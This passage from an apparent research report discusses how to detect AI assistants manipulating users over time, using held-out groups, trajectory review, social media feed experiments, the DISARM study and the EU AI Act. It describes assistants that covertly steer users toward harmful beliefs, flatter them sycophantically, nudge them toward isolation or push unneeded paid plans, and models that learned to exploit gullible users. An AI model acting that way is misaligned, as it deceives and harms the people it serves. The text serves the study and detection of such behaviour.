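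The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. However, it took several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common among rated conversations, but distortion potential also rose within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the rise. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or more vulnerable users may have started giving ratings.

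The researchers also say that better models may have given people fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations made up a larger share of the sample. The study's figures suggest that this effect was small. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 18.5% of all ratings in May to 16.3% in July. If all the missing complaints had been about harmless conversations, a flagged rate of 5% would have risen only to about 5.1%. But people's reasons for clicking thumbs-up may also have changed, and the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings wouldn't show that.

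A change in the mix of users can look like drift in each user. Suppose 1% of light users' conversations and 5% of heavy users' conversations contain a pattern. If heavy users' share of conversations grows from 20% to 40%, the overall rate rises from 1.8% to 2.6% even though no user's behaviour has changed. Something similar seems to happen in real chat logs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the user population as a whole moved towards the habits of its most active users, while individual users' behaviour persisted. It also found that Bing Copilot's users differed enough from those in WildChat, a public collection of chats, that results from WildChat may not apply to the average chatbot user.

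A developer can check whether a changing mix of users explains a trend by following the same people from month to month, or by calculating what the rate would have been if the mix had stayed fixed. Sharma and colleagues' study didn't link the rated conversations by user, so its trend can't show that anyone's conversations became more distorting as they used Claude for longer.

### What users and a preference model approve of

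Users didn't seem to mind distortion potential. They gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. The rate was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice in a way that didn't fit their values, probably because the classifier identified many of these conversations by the user's expressions of regret.

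These ratings don't show that people would choose a distorting reply over a better one, because users rated only the conversation they had, not a different version of it. Someone who wants a theory about a colleague confirmed may also be easier to please than someone who wants a working program. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so the mix of subjects is unlikely to explain it, but people within one area still want different things. It is safer to conclude only that approval ratings don't reliably reveal this kind of problem.

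The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores replies in place of human raters when developers train an assistant. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 that seemed most likely to draw a disempowering reply. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies, and Opus 4.5 labelled each reply as supporting or resisting disempowerment.

The preference model was used to pick the best of N replies, with N going up to 32. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as N grew. It would have risen if the model favoured such replies and fallen if it penalized them. A model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies therefore offered little protection on these prompts, although it didn't actively encourage disempowering replies either.

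How worrying this is depends on whether the labels were right. In one published example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks the AI to decide what to do next. One reply tells the user to stop working and eat something. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. The first was labelled disempowering, though many people would call it more helpful. The grader also sometimes labelled near-identical replies differently, which would hide any real preference. Since the prompts were chosen to provoke bad replies, the test doesn't show how often the preference model goes wrong in ordinary use.

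### Measuring change in the users

A developer has to measure users to find out whether an assistant changes them. For a memory feature, the developer could use the following procedure.

1. Before looking at any data, write down the outcomes, the survey questions, the dates and the subgroups to compare.
2. Randomly choose a group of new users who won't get the feature, and keep it from them for the whole study.
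3. Measure everyone before the feature starts and at the same times afterwards.
4. Compare how much each group changed, counting everyone assigned to the feature, including those who hardly used it.
5. Check the subgroups and the spread of the changes as well as the average.

Choosing outcomes in advance prevents a reviewer from testing one outcome after another until one looks significant. With twenty unrelated outcomes and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Choosing in advance also stops a developer from quietly dropping an outcome that looks bad.

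The held-out group, the users who don't get the feature, is the baseline for comparison, and its size limits the precision of the whole study. In the earlier example, with 10,000 users in each group, the standard error was 0.22 points. Measuring a million users with the feature instead of 10,000 would reduce it only to 0.16. Developers often want to keep held-out groups small because they expect users to like a feature, but a held-out group of 100 would raise the standard error to about 1.6 points, too large to distinguish a 1-point push from noise.

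Comparing changes instead of final levels makes the estimate more precise, even when users are randomly assigned to groups. In the same example, the standard error would be 0.35 points if we compared final ratings, instead of 0.22 for changes.

Step 4 keeps the comparison fair. People who use a memory feature heavily differ from those who ignore it, so dropping those who ignore it from only one group would undo the randomization. The comparison measures the average effect of offering the feature, which will be smaller than its effect on heavy users.

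### When opposite shifts cancel out

An average of zero can hide large effects. Suppose an assistant tends to agree with whatever its users already think. Half of them lean towards agreeing that seeing friends is worth the effort, and the assistant raises their agreement by 5 points. The other half lean towards disagreeing, and the assistant lowers their agreement by 5 points, so the average effect is zero. The table gives the average change in each half, with and without the assistant.

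| Users who at first | With the assistant | Held-out group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaned towards the statement | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| Leaned against it | −4 | +1 | −5 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracked only the bottom row would report no effect, although the AI had pushed everyone 5 points and left the two halves 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. Chandra and colleagues' fully sycophantic bot would produce a result like this.

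The held-out group also moved slightly towards the middle. This happens whenever people are grouped by their first answer, because some of those who gave a high rating were having an unusually good day. Without a held-out group, the company would see movements of 4 points and underestimate the effect.

Reviewers have to define subgroups by something measured before the feature started, such as each person's first rating or how isolated they were. If reviewers group people by how much they later used the assistant, the assistant may have influenced who is in each group.

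When reviewers don't know beforehand which subgroups will move in opposite directions, they can compare the spread of the changes. In this example, ordinary variation gives individual changes a standard deviation of 15.8 points, and adding a push of 5 points up or down raises it to 16.6. With 10,000 people in each group, that difference is more than four standard errors, so reviewers could detect it without splitting users by their starting opinion. The calculation assumes that changes are roughly bell-shaped, which survey answers often aren't, so the real test would be less sensitive.

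The average size of people's changes, ignoring direction, is a poor measure without a held-out group for comparison, because ordinary variation alone would produce an average change of nearly 13 points.

Averages also dilute severe harm to a few people. If the feature lowered 1% of users' scores by 30 points and affected nobody else, the mean would fall by 0.3 points, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Counting people who fell by more than 40 points would work somewhat better. About 57 of every 10,000 held-out users would fall that far through ordinary variation, compared with about 83 of every 10,000 users with the feature, a gap of about two standard errors.

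### Who becomes a heavy user, and what would have happened anyway

Many developers have no held-out group and compare heavy users with light ones. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant that has no effect on them. Of these, 1,000 are isolated and average two calls to friends a week, while the other 9,000 average six. Half of the isolated people become heavy users, compared with 5% of the rest. Heavy users would then average 3.9 calls a week and light users 5.8, entirely because isolated people were more likely to become heavy users.

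Comparing how much people change removes only part of this bias, because isolated people may already be withdrawing faster than others. People who are still using a chatbot after six months are also a selected group. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that how people wrote to a chatbot settled quickly. How they explored it in their early sessions correlated strongly with whether they kept using it. A difference between long-standing users and newcomers may therefore have existed from the first week.

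Outcomes also change over time for reasons unrelated to any assistant. Sharma and colleagues correlated each topic's monthly popularity with its monthly rate of distortion potential, and the correlation for mental health was 0.92. This doesn't establish that distortion attracts users, because any two things that rise over the same fourteen months tend to be strongly correlated, and the researchers say they can't rule out other explanations. Comparison with a held-out group helps account for such changes because the same seasons, news and trends affect that group too.

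### What randomized social media feeds changed

No developer has published a study on the scale described here in which it withheld an assistant's features for months and measured users' beliefs or friendships. The closest evidence comes from social media, where researchers have randomly assigned people to see different feeds.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants install a browser extension that could rearrange, add or remove posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives meant to reduce hostility or inform people better. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another inserted news from reliable sources. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American presidential election.

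The main outcome was affective polarization, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other one. The five alternatives reduced a combined index of it by an average of 0.027 standard deviations compared with the normal feeds. They narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Nobody could notice a change that small in one person, but the researchers point out that the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades.

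The researchers registered ten outcomes in advance, and three showed significant effects. If none of the effects were real and the outcomes were unrelated, three or more would be significant only about 1% of the time. This supports the conclusion that the feeds changed something, but it is weaker evidence that each of the three effects is real. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news.

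The effect showed little sign of building up. The researchers cite an earlier experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which reduced the gap by 2.1 points in ten days, more than the five alternatives did in several months. The comparison is loose because the algorithms and participants differed, but it fits an effect that levels off early better than one that keeps growing. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so many participants presumably kept seeing their normal feeds on their phones.

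In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in order of time. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Affective polarization and party loyalty didn't change.

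This is about three and a half times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion by a chatbot. The experiments measured different opinions, so the ratio means little in itself, but the larger effect shows that weeks of slanted exposure can measurably shift some political views. The shift seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the researchers caution that their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

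Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept roughly the same opinions as those who stayed, even though this part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. The researchers think the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them and seeing their posts after it was switched off. They acknowledge that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others from the start. They made up only 24% of participants and were older and more educated on average.

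The result suggests that a developer who takes memory away from a held-out group of existing users and sees no change could wrongly conclude that memory never influenced them. If the lonely man has already lost touch with his friends, deleting the assistant's notes won't restore those friendships, so the procedure above withholds the feature from new users. Experiments at Meta that replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones also found no effect on political attitudes, but they too could measure only the effect of switching an algorithm off.

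### Judging a system by preferences it has changed

Approval ratings have a further problem if a system can change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) used simulated users to compare an ordinary recommender with one penalized for shifting its users' preferences. It scored both against three sets of preferences: those users ended up with, those they had at the start, and those they would have had if recommendations had been random. Higher scores are better.

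| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Penalized recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender looks clearly better when judged by the users' final preferences, but it is worthless by the preferences they started with. A company that asked its users at the end whether they were satisfied would pick it, because it had shifted their preferences toward what it offered.

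Starting preferences aren't always the right standard either, since people also change their tastes for good reasons, such as learning more about a subject. The third row allows for some natural change, much as a held-out group does. The users were simulated, so the researchers could read their preferences directly, but a real developer would have to estimate them. When the study used estimated preferences, the ordinary recommender scored 1.28 on the starting preferences instead of −0.08, which made the problem look somewhat smaller. That was still far below the penalized recommender's score of 5.57.

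An assistant's developer could ask new users what they want from it and from their social lives, then compare their later behaviour both with those answers and with the behaviour of the held-out group. If the lonely man said in his first week that he hoped to see more of his friends, his satisfaction two months later would be weaker evidence that the assistant had served him well.

### Tracing a shift to its cause

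Even a well-run comparison measures only the effect of the memory feature as a whole. If users with memory call their friends less often than users without it, the cause could be the assistant's invitations to stay and talk, the notes it stores, or the extra time they spend with it. Looking for the cause in transcripts brings back the earlier problem, because users who receive more invitations may have asked for more company.

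A developer can separate some of these causes by randomizing which features each user gets. Suppose four groups get memory only, invitations only, both or neither. Compared with the group that gets neither, weekly calls are 0.1 lower with memory alone, 0.2 lower with invitations alone and 0.6 lower with both. The separate effects add up to 0.3, so the other 0.3 comes from combining the two features, perhaps because memory lets the assistant time its invitations better. This narrows the search to a type of message, but it doesn't identify which messages changed any one person.

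Reviewers also can't tell from the size or direction of a shift whether the influence was manipulative. Participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment had agreed to take part but didn't know which feed they had been given, and the alternative feeds changed how some of them felt about their political opponents, a change many people would welcome. If a feed produced the same 1.5-point shift by hiding true but unflattering stories about the other party, the survey result would be identical.

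## Deciding whether a measured influence was manipulation

The size of a change in belief doesn't show whether manipulation caused it. Suppose the students in a statistics course rate the statement "A study of twenty patients can prove that a drug works" at 60 out of 100 in September and 25 in December, while a similar class that didn't take the course stays at 60. The teacher has moved her students by 35 points, more than twice as far as chatbots with a hidden harmful aim have moved people in experiments, but nobody would call that manipulation. The survey results would be the same if she had done it by mocking anyone who defended a small study and leaving out the small studies that turned out to be right.

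A survey can measure how far people moved, but someone still has to judge how the influence worked. The table gives five questions to ask about a whole trajectory, with the lonely man as the example user.

| Question | Evidence | Who should judge | How that judge can err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the direction hidden? | System prompt, training records, memory log, and what he thought the assistant wanted | He judges what he noticed, and a trained reviewer judges the records | He may believe afterwards that he knew all along |
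| Did it exploit a weakness? | Whether the assistant pushes harder when he is low | A domain expert, such as a clinician | The expert may see illness in ordinary sadness |
| Whose interest did it serve? | Its advice when his interests and the company's conflict | A panel that includes outsiders | The panel may impose its own idea of a good life |
| Would he endorse the change? | His answer after seeing how it came about | He does, with a check against people who weren't exposed | The influence may have changed his standards |
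| Did it narrow his access to other views? | The options and people the assistant stopped mentioning | A domain expert, with a reviewer's counts | The expert may mistake one school of thought for the full range |

Reviewers shouldn't add the answers up into a score. Shen and colleagues separate whether an influence is manipulation from how wrong it is. Whether the influence is hidden, exploits a weakness or is tailored to one person bears on the first question. The second depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can undo the result, and how unequal the power is between the two sides. An assistant that secretly used the man's guilt to make him ring his sister would be manipulating him, even if the call did him good, but using the same guilt to sell him a subscription would be worse.

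### Finding the answers in the record

The man can read every invitation to stay in and talk, so the reviewer has to find out whether he could tell where they were leading. It is best to ask him before showing him any counts, because many people will remember having noticed the drift once they have seen a chart of it. The reviewer could ask whether the assistant's suggestions to see friends had become more frequent, become less frequent or stayed about the same since the spring. If 60 users of a drifting assistant answer this question and only 22 are right, they did about as well as random guessing, which would average 20 right answers.

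The reviewer can look for an exploited weakness by comparing how the assistant behaved on his bad evenings and on the others. Suppose 60 of the 200 replies come from sessions in which he says he feels lonely. Of those 60, 18 (30%) invite him to stay, compared with 14 of the other 140 (10%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But he might have felt lonely more often towards the end, when invitations were more common anyway, so the reviewer should compare evenings from the same few weeks. A clinician then has to judge whether the extra invitations were a reasonable response to a lonely person. An offer to talk that might be kind at midnight may be harmful at six in the evening, when he could still go out.

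Repeat visits are weak evidence of whose interest the assistant served, because a company also gains from an assistant that is good for people. Moments when the company's interest conflicts with the user's are more informative, such as when the user asks whether to go to a friend's dinner. The company gains if he stays in and chats, but he said in his first week that he wanted to see more of his friends. The panel should judge by what he said he wanted. Otherwise, members who think everyone needs company might excuse an assistant that covertly pushed a contented recluse into going out. Shen and colleagues warn that steering someone away from a considered personal choice can be good for society and still be paternalistic.

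Counting the man's sources isn't enough to show whether his access to other views narrowed. A good teacher also narrows what her students read when she tells them which websites to ignore, but they can still check her claims and argue back. So the reviewer can ask the man to give the best reason his sister would offer for visiting more often. If he could do this well in March but in May can only describe her as demanding, he has probably lost touch with her side of the argument. A quarrel could also explain the change, and the transcripts might show one.

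### What happened when users could see the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested whether people still follow a manipulative chatbot once they can see what it is doing. The 488 American participants each asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful belief on that topic, for example by nudging them towards risky financial decisions, and never to reveal this.

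About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged every reply that used a manipulative tactic. When participants clicked on a tagged reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be influencing the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. It also showed a summary that counted the tactics used over the whole conversation.

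On a 0–100 scale, participants without these disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 3.3 points for those with them. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The influence may have worked only because it was hidden, or the warning may have made people resist whatever came next, even if it was honest. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group saw warnings about an honest assistant. Suppose an honest assistant moved people by 10 points, and false warnings reduced that to 2. Warnings would then weaken any influence, and the DISARM result would be little evidence that the manipulative chatbot depended on concealment. If the honest assistant still moved people by about 9 points with the warnings, the result would be much better evidence.

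It is also unclear which part of the interface helped. DISARM revealed the tactics and the hidden aim together, and its summary ended by describing what a healthier assistant would have done, which is close to giving better advice. Some participants may also have reported less change because they could guess from the warning what the researchers expected. A follow-up study could reveal only the aim to one group and only the tactics to another.

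The participants' messages suggest that they often did not express any resistance they felt. In the group with disclosures, 40.5% of messages showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who more often replied without resistance also moved further towards the chatbot's goal, though they may have been easier to persuade from the start.

AI influence doesn't generally need concealment. In Kalla and colleagues' experiment, a single open argument moved policy attitudes about ten times as far as eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Similarly, a teacher can announce on the first day what she wants her students to believe by December and still succeed. DISARM may have differed because it exposed an aim that users had good reason to reject. The DISARM experiment is good evidence that the chatbot's influence mostly failed once people knew about it, but it doesn't show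 why.

In the lonely man's case, there may be no plan for a reviewer to expose. DISARM took its labels from the chatbot, which had to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement scores were only 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model's agreement with them never exceeded 0.11. A reviewer could still show him how the counts changed, as in a debriefing, but nobody has tested whether that would change what he does.

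### When the influence changes the standard

The influence that changed the man may also have changed the standards he would use to judge that change. Asking him whether he approves could therefore be unreliable, though it seems the most respectful test because it is his life.

Suppose he cares about company and peace. Over two months, his company falls by 3 points and his peace rises by 4. In March, company counts for 70% of his judgement and peace for 30%, so he would rate this change at

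0.7 · (−3) + 0.3 · 4 = −0.9

By May, the assistant has talked so often about how tiring people are that the weights have reversed:

0.3 · (−3) + 0.7 · 4 = +1.9

He would have rejected the change in March but approves of it in May, although both calculations use the same changes in how much company and peace he has. The simulated recommender that scored well on users' final preferences and badly on their original ones had the same effect.

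A user's objection is therefore stronger evidence than his approval. If he objects even after two months of influence that encouraged him to approve, that counts heavily against the assistant. His approval could mean either that the change was good for him or that the influence worked.

Objections can mislead too, especially if the reviewer has used the word "manipulation". At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers told everyone the chatbot's hidden aim and that it had been instructed to use manipulative tactics. Both groups then lowered their ratings of its advice. Those who hadn't seen the disclosures changed their ratings more sharply on three of five questions, probably because the news surprised them more. This shows that people can withdraw their approval once they learn how an influence worked. But the experiment's seven to ten exchanges are unlikely to have changed anyone's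 deeper values, and hearing the word "manipulative" might have lowered the ratings of sound advice as well. A reviewer should show the man the counts and the stored notes without labelling them.

### Asking people whose standards have not changed

When developers ask new users what they want from an assistant, they could also ask which changes in themselves the users would accept. In his first week, the man might say that he would welcome feeling calmer but wouldn't want to see his friends less, and that answer would remain on record whatever he says in May.

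People can't foresee every change they would be right to welcome. Someone who has never lived alone might rule out a quieter life that would suit him, and a student can't approve in advance of a theory she hasn't learned. A person's early standard may also be poor, for instance if a controlling partner spent years telling him that he needed constant company.

Asking about methods instead of results avoids part of this problem. A student can agree to be persuaded by evidence she can check, without knowing what she will end up believing. The man might accept open advice to spend more evenings at home, but not an assistant that mentions his friends less and less without telling him. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats consent similarly. In one example, an AI system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language,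 which the Commission doesn't consider manipulative if the system is open about it and users freely agree. Consent to a method should probably expire, since people may change their minds.

Reviewers can also ask comparable people who didn't use the assistant whether they find the change acceptable, ideally drawing them from a randomly chosen held-out group. Suppose 100 users and 100 non-users read the same account of how one user changed and how the assistant contributed. If 75 of the users find the change acceptable and only 20 of the non-users do, the gap is 55 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 43 to 67), and the assistant has apparently changed how people judge such cases.

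That could still be because the exposed users learned something. To check, reviewers can give the unexposed group the reasons that exposed users mention, such as sleeping better after a quiet evening. If acceptance rises from 20 to 70, information explains most of the gap. If it rises only to 25, a change in values is more likely. But some things are hard to learn from a description, and someone who has never enjoyed an evening alone may not be moved by reading that others do. The unexposed group's answers also don't show what this man would have wanted.

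A third approach is to reverse the direction of the influence. The reviewer describes an assistant that used the same method to push a user into going out every night, and asks the man whether that would have been acceptable. If he objects to the method there but not in his own case, he probably approves of the result rather than the method. This approach requires no second group, but people may guess the purpose of the question and give matching answers just to be consistent.

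These methods look for a standard that this assistant hasn't shaped. None of them finds one free of all influence, because parents, schools and friends shaped the man's values long before the assistant did. His approval deserves a good deal of weight if his early answers or the unexposed group support it. If they conflict with it, the reviewer should report the conflict and not simply accept his latest answer.

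### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about whether an influence can be manipulative if nobody meant it to be. Suppose the man's assistant drifts only because the memory fault keeps his complaints about friends and drops the pleasant evenings, and nobody at the company planned this or knows about it.

| What the account requires | Is the drift manipulation? |
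|---|---|
| Someone aimed to influence him covertly | No, it is a defect |
| Someone knew this was a likely side effect of another aim | No, unless the developer knew |
| Someone should have foreseen it | Yes, if similar drift was already well known |
| The influence worked by inducing a mistake instead of giving reasons | Yes, because the notes give a false picture of his friends and the advice passes it on |
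| The influence changed his behaviour for the worse | Yes, if he withdrew because of it |

Susser and colleagues' definition belongs in the first row. *Manipulation and the AI Act* discusses the next two, indirect intent and foreseeability. It illustrates indirect intent with Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing he is likely to hit the king. Likewise, a developer might aim to give users a friend while knowing this will keep them on the app for hours. Foreseeability is a weaker requirement, met if the developer could reasonably have expected the outcome.

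There are good reasons to require an aim before calling an influence manipulation. The word is an accusation, and a sad song or a badly placed shelf can influence people without anyone deserving blame. Dropping the requirement also makes it harder to distinguish a company that set out to trap users from one that made an error.

Requiring intent would exclude cases that look much like manipulation to the person affected. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned to treat gullible users differently, although nobody had told them to. Judging only by effects has the opposite problem, because it would count honest advice that turns out badly as manipulation. Judging by process seems best for deciding what happened to the user, and reviewers can then use intent to decide who is to blame.

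The answer may also change over time. Suppose the developer finds the memory fault in April, sees that affected users chat for longer, and decides not to fix it. From then on, the developer at least indirectly intends the drift, even if the assistant's replies stay the same. A review should therefore record when the developer learned of the pattern and what it did next.

### How the EU AI Act treats harm that accumulates

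Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

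The article doesn't specify how quickly the harm has to occur. The accompanying explanation, *Recital 29* on the European Commission's website, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". It also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the man's ability to read every message wouldn't necessarily put his assistant outside the ban.

In its guidelines, the European Commission notes that psychological harm may build up without being apparent at first, and it counts cumulative effects among the factors that make harm severe. Authorities can act before harm happens if it is reasonably likely. They would normally ask how a technique affects an average member of the targeted group, but for highly personalized manipulation they may consider a specific individual instead, which matters when an assistant drifts into manipulation with only a few users.

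The law does not require a human manipulator either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers widened the original proposal to include systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that isn't their objective. The Commission's guidelines apply this to systems that learn manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, whatever the provider intended. However, if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the ban doesn't apply to a provider that has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce likely significant harm. A developer that never looked for drift would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

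It is less clear whether the law covers a technique that exists only as a pattern. Under Recital 29, harm can accumulate, but Article 5 still requires the system to use a manipulative technique. The European Commission says techniques can have a compound impact when combined, which seems to assume that each one is recognizable by itself. A court could treat the changing proportions in the man's case as the technique, but this is less certain because the Commission also says the bans should be read narrowly, given the high fines.

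Causation is also hard to prove. The Regulatory Review reports the legal scholar Leiser's concern that designs which change behaviour incrementally may not meet the Act's threshold for causation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blames the conversations, but he was already in despair, so it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. Nobody brought a case. The paper concludes that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from prolonged conversations, even though it covers accumulated harm. The paper relies on a 2023 draft, but the final recital keeps the wording on accumulation and still doesn't require an intention to cause harm.

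Two of the Commission's examples show how much depends on the harm. The ban covers the kind of harm illustrated by a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages addiction-like use, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour. A companion designed to seem human falls outside the ban if this makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The lonely man's case is somewhere between the two, because he rings his friends less, which may or may not become a significant harm.

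Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but it wouldn't help him much. It covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the Commission says ordinary loneliness is none of these. Exploiting his loneliness could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

These readings could change because the guidelines are non-binding and authoritative interpretation is left to the Court of Justice of the European Union (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

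A reviewer should also decide separately whether an influence was manipulative and whether it was illegal. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and says the ban doesn't cover it because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. If users hadn't agreed to those techniques, a reviewer could reasonably call the chatbot manipulative and still conclude that Article 5 allows it.

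## Combining the methods, and using the results in training and release

None of the four kinds of evidence can show by itself what an assistant did, how the user changed, and whether the assistant caused the change. The table compares them and gives rough estimates of time and cost for a developer that already has the logs.

| | Message-level annotation | Trajectory-level review | Longitudinal user study | Aggregate outcome metric |
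|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Overt tactics, and trends if raters' counts are split by date | Drift, omissions, corrections and the effect of memory on replies | Change in people, and whether it grows or fades | Small average shifts and rare severe patterns |
| Misses | Omissions, faint drift and any effect on the user | Whether the user really changed, and why | Rare harms, and harms slower than the study | The mechanism, and opposite shifts that cancel out |
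| Time to a result | Days | Weeks | Two to six months | Days for transcript counts, months for outcomes |
| Cost | Low | About two hours of reading per twenty-session history | High, because thousands of people need paying | Low per user, but the developer has to withhold a feature |
| Privacy burden | Low if replies contain no personal details | High, because someone reads a person's whole history | Moderate, with consent | Moderate, with little data on each of many people |
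| Evidence of cause | None about users | Good for what memory does to replies, weak for users | Strong if randomized | Strong with a random held-out group, weak without one |

### One case through all four methods

Suppose a company offers a free assistant and a paid plan. Over twenty sessions in ten weeks, the assistant recommends the paid plan a little more often, including to people who have no use for it. The numbers in this example are invented.

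The company has to prepare the last comparison first, because it can't recreate it if it waits until someone complains. When it launches the assistant, it randomly gives 50,000 new users a version that mentions the paid plan only if they ask about it or need something the free plan lacks. Another 50,000 get the ordinary version.

Message ratings come next because they take little work. For users who have completed twenty sessions, raters label 1,000 replies from the first five sessions and 1,000 from the last five. They find pressure or deception in only 5 of the 2,000 replies, so the assistant would pass a pass-or-fail review. But they also apply a neutral label, "favours the paid plan", to 50 of the early replies and 90 of the late ones. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

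The rise justifies reading whole histories because it might be innocent, since people who use an assistant for ten weeks may outgrow the free plan. Reviewers read 40 complete histories, which takes one person about 89 hours at 20 seconds a message. In the first five sessions, they find 100 replies that favour the paid plan, and 70 of them follow a question about it or a real need for it. In the last five sessions, there are 180 such replies, but only 63 have such a reason. Recommendations without such a reason have therefore risen from 30 to 117. They rose in 29 of the 40 histories and fell in 8, so a few unusual users don't explain the trend. When the reviewers repeat some of the questions in fresh conversations, the assistant favours the paid plan in 6% of replies with an empty memory and 15% with the memory from session twenty.

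The reviewers could have stopped there if unprompted recommendations had not increased. They did increase, and the company could fix the memory system without more evidence. A study of users is worthwhile if the company claims that the extra recommendations help people find a plan they like, or if it needs to know whether it owes anyone a refund.

The study randomly assigns 4,000 new volunteers to the two versions for ten weeks. At the end, the 2,000 people with the ordinary assistant rate the paid plan's value 2 points higher on a 0–100 scale than the other group does (95% confidence interval about 1 to 3). In the ordinary group 160 people subscribe, compared with 120 in the other group. Four weeks later, the researchers show subscribers how much they have used the paid features and ask whether they would buy the plan again. In the ordinary group 64 say no, compared with 30 in the other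 group. So the ordinary assistant leads to 40 more subscriptions, and the number of regretted subscriptions rises by 34.

The held-out group then shows how much this matters outside a study. After three months, 5.6% of users with the ordinary assistant have subscribed, compared with 5.0% of the held-out group. The share who subscribed and then cancelled is 1.4%, compared with 1.0%. Among a million users, that is 6,000 more subscribers and 4,000 more cancellations. A sales dashboard that counted only new subscriptions would leave out the cancellations, so the result would look like a success.

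| Method | Result (invented) | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Message ratings | Replies favouring the plan rise from 5% to 9% | A rise over sessions, even if every reply passes |
| Review of 40 histories | Unprompted recommendations rise from 30 to 117 | A rise that users' needs don't explain |
| Ten-week study | 40 more subscriptions, 34 more regretted ones | More regretted purchases, or an estimate too imprecise to rule them out |
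| Held-out group | 0.6 points more subscribers, 0.4 points more cancellations | Repair, refunds and a repeat of the comparison |

Reviewers should read some conversation histories of heavy or isolated users regardless of the ratings, because pooled counts can hide an assistant that steers only a few users.

### Why a flag needs a second stage

When an assistant affects only a few users, the developer has to find them. Suppose it affects 1,000 of a million users, and an automatic screen flags 80% of the affected users (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

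| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 7% of the flagged users are true cases, because the screen wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users, who outnumber affected users 999 to 1. The screen would need a specificity of about 99.92% for half of its flags to be right.

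A rate of 1 in 1,000 is realistic for the problems developers already screen for. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of emotional dependence. With the same screen, 5% of the flags for psychosis or mania would be correct, and 11% of those for emotional dependence. OpenAI calls its figures rough, and they count users in difficulty whether or not an assistant manipulated them.

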